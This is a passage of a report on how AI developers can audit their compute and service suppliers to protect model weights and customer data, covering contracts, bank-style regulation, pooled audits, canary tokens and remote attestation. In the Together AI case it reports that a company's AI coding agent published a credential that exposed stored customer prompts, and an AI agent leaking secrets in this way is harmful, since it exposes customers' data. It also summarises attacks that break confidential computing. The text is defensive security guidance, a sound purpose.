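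A lab has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once it owes a minimum payment regardless of use, a threat to leave isn't very convincing. It regains some power each time it buys more, which large labs do often. Anthropic signed its hosting agreement with Google in March 2026 and amended it through October. Each amendment was a chance to ask for a right to inspect, and an internal auditor can check whether anyone at Anthropic did so. If the negotiators asked only for more chips at a lower price, the auditor has found a weakness in the lab's purchasing process.

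As an investor, Amazon also has a financial reason to protect Anthropic that an ordinary supplier lacks. It valued its holdings of Anthropic's notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the theft of a model reduced that value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment.

That reason isn't a substitute for an inspection. Amazon would lose from a theft, but it could also lose from a published report that made a theft look likely, so it may prefer to fix problems quietly. A company can also care a great deal about a customer and still not know that one of its controls has stopped working. Microsoft's failure to replace its signing key didn't come from a lack of financial motive.

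Demand for chips also affects how far a developer can audit its provider. When capacity is scarce, a provider can often sell to someone else or keep the machines for its own models. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A lab that needs 100,000 chips next month will probably accept a weak audit clause to get them. If chips become plentiful, the same lab might get an inspection just by asking, provided its contracts come up for amendment then.

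Today a lab could realistically ask for an independent inspection of the sites that only it uses, a log of every time the provider's staff work on the machines there, and written answers each quarter to a short list of technical questions. These requests are narrow, and none of them gives the lab's own employees free access to the provider's systems. A provider that hopes to sell the lab another $50 billion of computing has some reason to agree.

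### Do several clouds help?

A lab with several providers can recover more easily from an outage and bargain better. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to assign work among them. If one provider refuses to answer a security question, Anthropic can at least try to place its next order with another.

But each provider that holds the weights gives a thief another place to try. If the chance of a theft at any one provider were 2% a year, and the chances were independent, a lab with four providers would face about a 7.8% chance of at least one theft a year. The real percentages are unknown, and a lab could reduce its risk more by replacing a weak provider than by using fewer providers.

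The lab can get many of the benefits of several clouds without putting every model in all of them. It might train its most capable model with the two providers that have given it the best evidence, and send the others only models it has already released. The auditor can check whether the lab follows this rule by looking at where the model files are, since engineers who are short of chips have an incentive to copy a model to wherever there is space.

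Smaller providers have more reason to cooperate. Anthropic's commitment to Nscale, a GPU cloud, is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue a year, on Cape Fear Advisors' figures, so Nscale would find it hard to refuse Anthropic an inspection. But a company that has to grow that much will quickly hire many people, open sites and write new procedures. A developer that inspected the company's current controls would learn little about the controls it will have when most of the capacity arrives.

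GPU clouds also bring financial risks that hyperscalers mostly don't. Anthropic has warned that some of its providers depend on outside financing to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if financing becomes scarce. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another GPU cloud, ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility. Some GPU clouds also borrow against their chips, so the auditor should ask what happens to a lab's data if a lender seizes the machines, and whether the lab can wipe them first.

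SpaceX is a special case because it is a large company that earns much of its revenue from Anthropic, and either company will soon be able to end the contract with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors expects this to be the first of Anthropic's large contracts to end, because the capacity is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with its own leased sites. This forecast gives an auditor a good reason to test the exit plan now. Anthropic should know which machines hold its weights, who will delete them, and what proof of deletion it will get from SpaceX, which builds competing models.

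### Leased sites and Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct, the company's programme of dedicated leased sites, changes who controls some of the layers. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first of these sites began operating in 2026 and that the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Some of the chips come from Broadcom on five-year leases.

| Layer | Hyperscaler | Dedicated leased site |
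|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The provider or its landlord | The partner that runs the site |
| Firmware | The provider and the chip makers | Chip and server makers, with updates probably under the lab's control |
| Software that separates customers | The provider | Largely unnecessary, because there is one customer |
| Staff with access | The provider's engineers | The partner's technicians and the lab's own engineers |

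The right-hand column partly depends on terms that Anthropic hasn't published, especially those on who manages the servers' software. If Anthropic manages it, its internal auditors can test firmware updates and administrators' access without asking permission. If the contract lets them in, they can also visit the building without exposing another customer's data.

The lab then has more companies to check. A single site may involve a landlord, an operator, a power supplier, a company that leases the chips and the firms that made them. A hyperscaler normally coordinates many of these for its customers, and its SOC report covers at least some of the work. With leased sites, the lab has to collect the evidence itself. It also has to arrange for any storage in the equipment to be wiped before the equipment is returned at the end of each lease.

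Some of Anthropic's arrangements for power and data centres have initial terms of 20 years. If Anthropic leaves an inspection right out of such a contract, it could lack that right through several generations of chips. Its auditors should therefore review the standard contract for these sites before the company signs many more.

Being able to inspect a site doesn't make it safer. Hyperscalers have many years' experience running data centres, and a new operator that is willing to be audited may have worse guards, older procedures and fewer people watching the logs. For the first few years, the auditors may well find more problems at the leased sites than they saw in a hyperscaler's reports, partly because they have better access and partly because the controls are weaker. To separate the two causes, they could send the hyperscalers the same written questions, about things such as key replacement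 and staff access, and compare the answers with what they found on site.

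## How have banks and their supervisors handled the same dependence?

Banks rely on the same few cloud companies. The UK Treasury found that two-thirds of UK firms used the same four providers (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). EU law requires banks, unlike AI developers, to have a contract that lets them inspect any cloud provider they use for important work.

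That helps the bank's negotiators a great deal, because they can truthfully tell Amazon that they aren't allowed to sign without the clause, and Amazon knows that every other EU bank needs it too. An AI lab can't make this argument because it has no similar law to cite.

Supervisors have also negotiated on banks' behalf. The Dutch central bank worked with Microsoft in 2013 to make audit rights available in the Netherlands, according to *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, a submission to the European Banking Authority (EBA).

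### What EU law puts in the contract

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Its main contract rule, quoted in Advisera's *Article 30*, covers services that support critical or important functions. The contract must give the bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", which is far more than Google's ordinary terms offer customers. The provider must cooperate fully, and no other agreement or policy may obstruct these rights.

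DORA lets a bank and its cloud provider agree on another form of assurance instead of an inspection if the inspection would affect other clients' rights. Most cloud data centres hold many clients' data, so a provider can object on these grounds almost anywhere, but the bank has to agree to the substitute.

Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lists the ways a bank can check a provider, including the bank's own internal audit, an audit by an appointed firm, and pooled audits and tests with other customers. In some of those tests, hired specialists attack the systems as a real intruder would. Banks may also use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but for important functions they can't rely only on those over time. They must check that the reports cover the relevant systems and keep the right to do their own audit.

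A lab could adopt that rule even if no law required it. For example, it might accept a cloud provider's SOC 2 report for two years and require a direct test in the third.

DORA covers only technology suppliers. On 18 September 2026 the EBA published separate guidelines for suppliers of other services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). These guidelines are probably the closest banking parallel for firms that sell human labour to a lab.

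### Supervisors with power over the supplier

In the EU, UK and US, financial supervisors can also examine some suppliers themselves.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | DORA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 | Bank Service Company Act of 1962 |
| Suppliers covered | 19, named in November 2025 | Nine, named in July and November 2026 | Any company that performs certain services for a bank under contract |
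| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Gather information, make and enforce rules | Examine the service as if the bank performed it |
| What customers learn | Risks behind the recommendations | Incidents, and information for managing their own risks | Examination reports, if they are client banks |

None of these regimes moves responsibility away from the bank.

#### The EU's list of 19

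DORA requires financial companies to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected data from those registers before assessing which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Almost any lab with a good supplier list could do a similar assessment internally by checking whether several of its suppliers share a subcontractor.

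The list includes cloud, data centre and network providers as well as firms that make technology for finance, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle are on it, and all four supply OpenAI. Accenture, one of the firms that may review content flagged by OpenAI's models, is also on the list.

If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, an overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, every day for up to six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total. These fines don't apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation, but the overseer can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

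EU inspectors have less power abroad, where they can visit a site only if the provider consents and the local authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Texas, so the limit on visits would matter to a lab that hoped to benefit from EU inspections.

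After a year, few results are public. The first annual report under DORA found that third parties caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In January 2026 the EU authorities signed an agreement with UK regulators to cooperate on oversight. No finding about a named cloud provider's controls appears to be public. Inspectors may have found and fixed problems in private, but a lab that isn't a financial company can't learn from them.

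#### The UK's nine critical third parties

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

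The UK rules emphasize information sharing more. PRA (2024), the UK banking regulator's rules, has chapters on scenario testing, self-assessment, incident reporting and information sharing with firms. UK Finance (2024), the banks' trade body, had asked that suppliers share their risks, test results and dependencies, with safeguards for confidential material. An AI lab would want the same information from its cloud provider.

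But the rules don't entitle a lab to any of it. "Firms" here means regulated financial companies, and the oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier sells to them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A training cluster would normally fall outside it. If the cluster shares login systems or management software with a bank's services, a fix made for the bank may also protect the lab, but nobody has to tell the lab.

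UK regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for the oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

#### The older American power

US bank supervisors have had a version of this power since long before cloud computing. When a bank pays another company to do certain kinds of work, supervisors can examine that work as though the bank had done it itself, without first designating the company.

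Supervisors with this power haven't always had easy access. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia, where they could read some documents only on Amazon's laptops and could take nothing away. A lab's auditors should expect similar limits, since even a central bank's examiners faced them, but reading a document on a supplier's laptop is still far better than reading a summary of it.

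### What American banks could not find out

The US Treasury examined banks' use of the cloud in *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (2023). It found that financial companies often lacked the information they needed to understand a service's risks and monitor the service. It also warned that cloud providers could have outsized bargaining power in contract negotiations because there are so few of them, a problem that was worst for smaller banks.

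Even heavily regulated customers, whose supervisors had a legal right to examine the provider, complained of much the same problem that AI labs have. US supervisors expect banks to negotiate suitable audit rights, but they set out this expectation mostly in guidance, which gives a US bank a weaker argument in negotiations than an EU bank has.

The Treasury report imposed no new requirements. In May 2023 the government set up a steering group of regulators and financial companies, and in July 2024 Treasury and an industry council published voluntary documents, including a shared vocabulary, advice on contract terms and ways to make cloud services easier to monitor. These can help a small bank ask its cloud provider better questions, but they don't oblige the provider to answer.

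### How a pooled audit works

In a pooled audit, several customers inspect a supplier together. The best-documented example is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a not-for-profit association of regulated European financial institutions. It had 39 members in April 2021, according to Urbas (2021) of Google Cloud.

Deutsche Börse Group's *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group* describes a group open to institutions that must carry out unrestricted cloud audits under regulation. Members have to involve their own lawyers and auditors, pay their own costs and budget for travel. An AI lab has no such obligation, so it couldn't join on these terms.

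Members sign a collaboration agreement, and the cloud provider waives parts of its confidentiality agreements with them. Without the waiver, two banks that had each seen the same AWS document might not be able to discuss it with each other.

The group used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a public list of cloud security controls, for its 2024 audit of AWS. Customers and the provider agree on the scope and method of a pooled audit, according to *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, a separate submission to the EBA. The provider therefore has some influence over what the auditors test, though less than when it commissions its own SOC report.

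Fieldwork for the 2024 audit took place at two locations, one in Europe and one in North America, according to AWS (2025). Google's 2020 audit was entirely remote because of the pandemic. Remote auditors can interview engineers and inspect records on a screen, but they can't physically test whether a door is locked.

The agreement lets members discuss methods with newcomers but not a particular provider's results. The public therefore mostly hears about these audits from the audited companies.

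AWS reports that it "successfully completed" the 2024 audit, which covered data protection, incident response, access controls and operational resilience. Outsiders can tell from this that the audit finished, but not how many problems the banks found, how serious they were or whether AWS fixed them. The 2023 audit was AWS's fifth with the group, so the arrangement is at least sustainable. The fact that the audits continue is weak evidence that they find much, because the banks would have to audit AWS somehow anyway.

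A lab deciding whether to copy the banks' pooled audits would most want to know what they find that SOC reports miss, but this information doesn't seem to be public. The lab could ask a bank's auditors for a general impression, though confidentiality would probably prevent them from giving examples.

Pooled audits are also slow to set up. In London, the accounting firm Grant Thornton helped develop a separate pooled audit group in 2019. WCIT (2025), a City of London body for technology professionals, announced the group's first completed audit in January 2025.

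Banks have found cheaper ways to cooperate too. The European Cloud User Coalition, which had 32 members in 2024, agreed on a checklist of 200 questions on security, contracts and other matters, according to Commerzbank's *Greatest possible Efficiency and Flexibility for Companies*. In Singapore, the banks' association wrote guidelines so that a provider can be examined once for all its bank customers. The banks choose the criteria, so a provider can't pass by setting itself easy controls.

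### Could AI developers do the same?

Banks have a much stronger financial reason than labs to pool audits. If 39 banks shared the $1.92 million inspection in the earlier example, each would pay about $49,000. Two labs sharing it would save $960,000 each, which is trivial compared with their cloud bills. A better reason for labs to pool audits is that the provider's few firmware specialists would have to explain their systems once instead of twice.

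The small number of labs is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but few other frontier developers rent from all three on a similar scale. A finding about one customer's badly configured server can stay anonymous in a group of 39 banks, but if the group were two labs, each would know that a problem on someone else's cluster was the other lab's.

Labs also guard details that banks have less reason to hide from each other. A rival that knew how many chips are in a data hall, how they are connected and when a large job will start could work out when a lab's next model is coming. And the provider would have to let two competitors inspect its defences instead of one.

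A joint audit could avoid most of this by covering only what the labs share:

- how the provider screens and monitors engineers who can reach customers' machines
- who can install firmware, and how many people must approve it
- how often the provider replaces its signing keys
- whether it wipes or destroys drives before they leave a site
- how quickly it tells customers about a suspected breach

An independent firm could do the fieldwork and give every lab the same report. Each lab would separately commission work on its own clusters, and the other labs would never see the results. The labs could also invite drug companies or chip designers, which have valuable secrets of their own. A larger group would make the findings harder to trace to one customer.

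The bank regimes would also need adapting for AI labs, because they focus on keeping services running. Around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside providers, and malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Theft is a bigger threat to labs than outages, so a lab that copied the banks' test plan would probably spend too much time on backups and too little on insiders.

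Singapore's approach may suit labs better than a joint visit. Two or three labs could write 20 precise controls for machines that hold model weights and ask each hyperscaler to have its accountants test them. No lab's employees would need to enter a rival's building. The accountants would still work for the hyperscaler, but the hyperscaler could no longer choose all the controls they tested.

#### What competition law would constrain

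Competition law in the US and EU restricts agreements between rivals, including those about a shared supplier. Labs could probably agree on which security controls to test. They would take a much bigger risk by agreeing on prices, sharing plans for buying chips or promising each other to stop buying from a provider that failed. A joint refusal to buy can be an illegal boycott even when it has a good reason.

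The audit firm should keep each lab's information separate, lawyers should approve the agenda of any meeting, and each lab should decide alone how to respond to the report. Responding separately weakens the audit, because a provider can ignore one unhappy customer more easily than two acting together.

In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, which offers some reassurance. But auditing a supplier goes further than warning about an attack, so labs would still need their own legal advice.

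Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety, though the request wasn't specifically about suppliers. A narrow security audit may not need a waiver, but a joint threat to leave a provider probably would.

#### Has anyone proposed it?

No lab, regulator or industry body appears to have publicly proposed that AI developers jointly audit cloud providers. The obvious host would be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which leading developers already share some safety and security information. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the forum, so it would be organising an inspection of its own members. Labs would need a separate committee that excludes those three companies, or a different host.

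Financial regulators might create some pressure first. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's test for critical suppliers in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They named no developer and gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

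A designated lab would itself be audited, as a supplier to banks. An overseer could ask how the lab manages its cloud providers, and the lab could then tell Amazon that a regulator wanted the evidence. The questions would mostly concern services that banks use, so they might not cover an unreleased model on a training cluster.

Labs that sell to EU banks may already have a reason to ask their cloud providers for inspection rights. If a bank uses a lab's model for an important function, DORA requires a right to inspect the lab, and the bank may need similar rights over the cloud company that runs the model. An internal auditor should check the lab's bank contracts against its cloud contracts. If the lab has promised a bank an inspection that its cloud provider can refuse, the auditor can report this from the contracts alone.

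## What can a developer verify by technical means?

A developer can check some of a supplier's promises with its own keys, its own records and signed evidence from the chips. Some of these checks work even when the supplier won't allow an inspection. Each still requires trust in somebody, and the auditor should record who that is.

| Check | What it can show | Whom the developer still has to trust |
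|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys the developer holds | Nobody can open the stored files without asking the developer | Whoever controls the machine that opens them |
| Access logs | Who opened what, and when | Whoever runs the system that writes the log |
| Planted marker data | Somebody read a file and used what was in it | Almost nobody, but a lack of alarms proves little |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip started the software the developer approved | The chip maker, the people who can touch the machine and the programmers |

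### Keys and logs

Cloud companies encrypt stored files by default, but they normally hold the keys too, so this mainly protects against someone who steals a drive. A lab can instead control a key inside the provider's key service. A better option is to keep the key on its own server outside the provider's cloud, so that the provider's systems need that server to unlock a file. Amazon and Google both sell services that work with keys held this way.

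The auditor can test this arrangement with a harmless file. The lab's engineers set the key server to refuse every request for the file's key, and the auditor then tries to open the file from a rented machine. If it still opens an hour later, the provider has another key or has kept an unencrypted copy.

Encrypting a model's weights with a key held by the lab protects them in storage, but the protection ends when the model runs, because the weights are then decrypted in the machine's memory. Encryption therefore protects a retired model in storage much better than one in use.

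The key server also produces a log that the provider can't edit, unlike the logs of staff access that providers supply. Suppose a lab started 640 machines in a week and its key server unlocked the weights 643 times. Two of the extra requests came from machines that crashed and restarted. If nobody can explain the third, someone may have opened the weights on a machine the lab doesn't know about. The auditor should check that the lab stores its logs away from the rented machines, since an intruder with administrator rights on those machines could delete any logs kept there.

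### Planted secrets and the OpenRouter case

A canary token is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a key to an empty account. If a lab puts a different token in every file it sends to suppliers, any use of a token shows which file someone read and which supplier had it. NVIDIA has described how to add such tokens to model files so that the owner can detect a theft.

Dragos, an industrial security company, used this method on inference providers, which run AI models for other businesses. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November, the researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin,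 2026).

Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, one of them since mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest theft. During a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider, each in a single request. The thief took every request, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems and were almost certainly stolen too.

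Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. A provider could keep that promise and still lose the data to a thief who copies it on arrival.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, logged the requests and tried the passwords they found in them. One routing company forwarded some traffic to that marketplace without telling its customers, though it later told Dragos it had stopped. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that resell the lab's models.

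OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and taken 125 endpoints (each is one provider's connection for one model) off its zero data retention list. It removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so Dragos did not catch all 125 breaking the promise. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the researchers' test to run continuously and will require validation before it restores any endpoint.

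The providers' replies varied. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that an incident involved some of their prompts from June and July. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company explained that it had collected samples of prompts for software testing, and that one of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the stored samples. An intruder downloaded the samples, including five of the planted credentials.

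*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a different explanation, which MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, gave on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, even where the customer had asked for zero retention. It turned this off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links and reported no sign that prompts had otherwise reached outsiders. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, more cautiously advised users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

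MiniMax's account shows why a planted key is better evidence that someone read a prompt than a planted link is. A security scanner may open a link without anyone reading the prompt, but it is unlikely to log in with a key.

A lab could run the same kind of test on its annotation contractors by putting different fake credentials in each contractor's instructions, but it must plant enough of them. If a thief copies everything but tries only 1% of the credentials, chosen at random, the lab has an 18% chance of an alarm with 20 planted credentials and an 87% chance with 200. A thief who wants only the instructions may never try any. To test Amazon, the lab should plant credentials for another company's service, because an Amazon insider might be able to look up an Amazon account and see that it is empty.

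### How attestation works

Confidential computing tries to close the gap that customer-held keys leave while a model is running. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and stops other software, including the provider's, from reading it. Remote attestation gives a distant customer signed evidence that this protection is on and of which software the machine started. For model weights, it works like this:

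1. The lab encrypts the weights before it uploads them and keeps the key on its own server.
2. When a rented machine starts, the chip measures the software by computing a fingerprint of it. Changing a single character would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The lab sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number, the fingerprint and its own settings with a secret key whose authenticity the chip maker vouches for. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
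4. The lab's server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks that the fingerprint matches software the lab has approved, that the chip's firmware is recent and that debugging, which could expose the memory, is off.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only that protected machine can open. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

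A server with AI chips usually produces separate evidence for its main processor and for each AI chip, and the lab has to check all of it. Otherwise a protected processor could send the weights to an unprotected chip.

An auditor should test whether the server withholds the key when it should, since a server that releases the key to every machine would look fine in normal use. The auditor can ask engineers to change one line of the approved software, turn on debugging or send yesterday's signed report, and the server should refuse to release the key each time. The auditor should also find out who can add a fingerprint to the approved list. An employee who can do that alone can approve software that copies the weights, and every later check will pass.

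### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. In November 2026, for example, an attacker used a flaw in the software that serves models at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The hardware protected the machine from its operator, but the attacker was running code inside the protected area.

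Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had already noted part of the weakness in August, when it found that some control functions required no password. Teemoon's reviewers missed the two further flaws that made an attack possible. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of confidential inference software, from 2025, so a developer shouldn't assume that publicly readable code has been checked.

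The protection also has to be switched on. Phala sells only confidential inference and appears to be one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. Miller says its breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and thinks proper use of the protection should have stopped the theft. A customer whose own software checked the signed evidence before sending each prompt might have noticed the bypass. Many customers probably rely on a provider's statement that it uses confidential computing, which is no better evidence than any other supplier statement.

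The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that read data as it passed between the processor and memory in modern servers. In September 2026, another team disclosed DDRop, an attack in which someone who controls a server's software and briefly gets physical access could defeat both Intel's and AMD's protections with a device that costs under $200 (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). On Intel's system, the researchers could make an attacker's machine pass the start-up check as a trusted one.

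The Mior and Skyfall attacks followed two months later. Both let a malicious host read protected machines on AMD processors, and Mior could also let the host fake the signed report. The attacks require control of the software that manages the server, which a cloud provider already has. The researchers demonstrated them only in a laboratory. AMD dates its first fixes to 12 August but planned to send server makers further firmware in November and December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

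The provider's own staff are best placed to carry out these attacks, and confidential computing is supposed to make it unnecessary to trust them. Guards, cameras and records of who opened a server therefore still matter. The lab can also set its key server to refuse machines with old firmware. An auditor can ask what the minimum version is and when the lab last raised it. If the lab uses AMD processors and last raised the minimum before August 2026, this counts as an audit finding.

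No check by the developer can rule out a dishonest chip maker, which could defeat attestation by building in a hidden way to read memory or by signing certificates for fake chips. Attestation also does not guarantee availability, since the provider can still switch the machine off. The signed report usually identifies the chip but not the building it is in, so the developer has to match chip numbers against the provider's inventory to find out where a chip is.

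### Which AI chips support it?

| Chips | Who vouches for the AI chip | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia | Confidential computing since the H100; protection across a whole rack with Vera Rubin, announced in January 2026 |
| Google TPUs | Google | Google has used them in a protected service for its own Gemini models since November 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | Amazon offers attestation of the software on rented servers, including servers with AI chips |

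OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are older than Vera Rubin, so it probably couldn't have used Nvidia's whole-rack protection for that work. Google's service also doesn't show what a lab renting TPUs can check. The lab should ask for a signed report from the same type of machine it plans to rent, and try to verify it before signing the contract.

When a cloud provider runs Nvidia's AI chips, one company vouches for the chip and another runs the data centre, so a thief would need to get past both. Google fills both roles for its TPUs, as Amazon does for Trainium. Attestation could still protect Anthropic against a rogue engineer at Google, but not against Google itself, which makes the chip, signs the evidence, runs the machine and develops competing models. Anthropic's auditors should therefore weigh attestation differently depending on the chip.

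In 2024 OpenAI called for chips that would keep model weights encrypted until they reached the GPU. In 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published a paper on confidential inference that covered protecting both users' data and model weights. OpenAI has also published a white paper, and said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller.

Private inference is mainly meant to convince customers that the lab can't read their prompts, so the lab is the supplier under test. But a lab that builds it will have much of what it needs to test its own cloud providers. Training is harder to protect than inference because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and encryption can slow that exchange. An unreleased model may therefore have weaker protection during training than after release.

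### The Fireworks breach

None of these checks helps much if a lab gives a supplier a working key to the lab's systems. Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company first reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. By 9 November it had found that the intruder had also reached billing records and, for a few customers, datasets and incomplete model weights.

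A second intrusion followed on 24 October. The attacker came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, according to the company's notice, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Customers' data was therefore at risk through a company that many of them had probably never heard of.

David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the notices from Fireworks and three of its customers:

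| Customer | What the attacker reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks | Theft of drivers' personal data, including driver's licence details |
| Cursor, a coding tool | Stored records of what its coding agents had done | Credentials in the records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours |
| Notion, a workspace app | Transcripts of chats with its AI | Notion warned the affected customers |

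Each company traces its incident to Fireworks, but none has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused all three. State notices list at least 7,870 people affected by Uber's incident (Bureau of AI, *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, 2026). *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion's transcripts came from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and that most of them couldn't be linked to a customer.

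Uber's alerts never fired. The attacker was using Fireworks' valid credentials, so the activity may have looked like Fireworks' normal work. Uber needed an alert for when a supplier logged in from a new address or read far more data than usual, because an alert for failed logins would not have caught someone with valid credentials.

Cursor's case was worse in one respect, because the first key led to others. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a folder of records that still contained credentials. A review of the key's permissions would have listed the folder but not what those credentials could open.

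Faster notice alone would not have protected Uber's data. Fireworks noticed the misuse on 6 October, the attacker read the data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Fireworks' notice would have missed the 48-hour deadline that OpenAI sets for its suppliers, but a notice that met the deadline could still have come after the theft. Notion was told on 2 November, 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion and nine days after the second.

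*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks has found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its live inference service, which uses zero data retention by default. Notion nevertheless lost chat transcripts. Both statements can be true if the transcripts were in a stored dataset, since a promise about live requests needn't cover files that a customer uploads. An auditor who sees "zero data retention" in a supplier's documents should ask which products it covers.

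### Testing the credentials a supplier holds

The auditor first lists every credential the supplier has. The lab's login system and cloud accounts show the credentials the lab has issued, but engineers may also have pasted keys into the supplier's settings pages, as Fireworks' customers did for evaluation jobs. The auditor should also ask the supplier for a list of the secrets it stores, giving only their names and dates, and compare it with the lab's records.

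Next, an engineer makes a test credential with the same permissions as each real one and tries to open things with it, including from an address the supplier never uses. The engineer also searches whatever opens for passwords and keys, and repeats the test with any that work. Finally, the auditor tells the team on call, without warning, to treat the supplier as compromised, and times how long each credential keeps working. The results for an annotation contractor might look like this:

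| Credential | Purpose | What it opened | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Reading one folder of tasks | That folder and two years of old projects | 25 minutes |
| Upload token | Returning finished labels | Uploads only | 10 minutes |
| Engineer's login | Fixing failed uploads | Uploads, and a log containing another team's password | 15 minutes for new logins, 12 hours for a session already open |

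These figures are invented, but the last one reflects a common problem. Disabling an account doesn't always end an open session, so this lab needs 12 hours to shut the contractor out. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. The other team's password also needs replacing, and the auditor should time that too.

The same exercise can test the alerts. The engineer downloads several hundred planted files with the test credential, and the auditor records whether an alarm goes off, who sees it and what they do.

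Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks on the day it received the warning. A lab whose product stops working without the supplier may hesitate to do the same, so the exercise should include running for an hour without that supplier.

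## How can bought training data be traced and checked?

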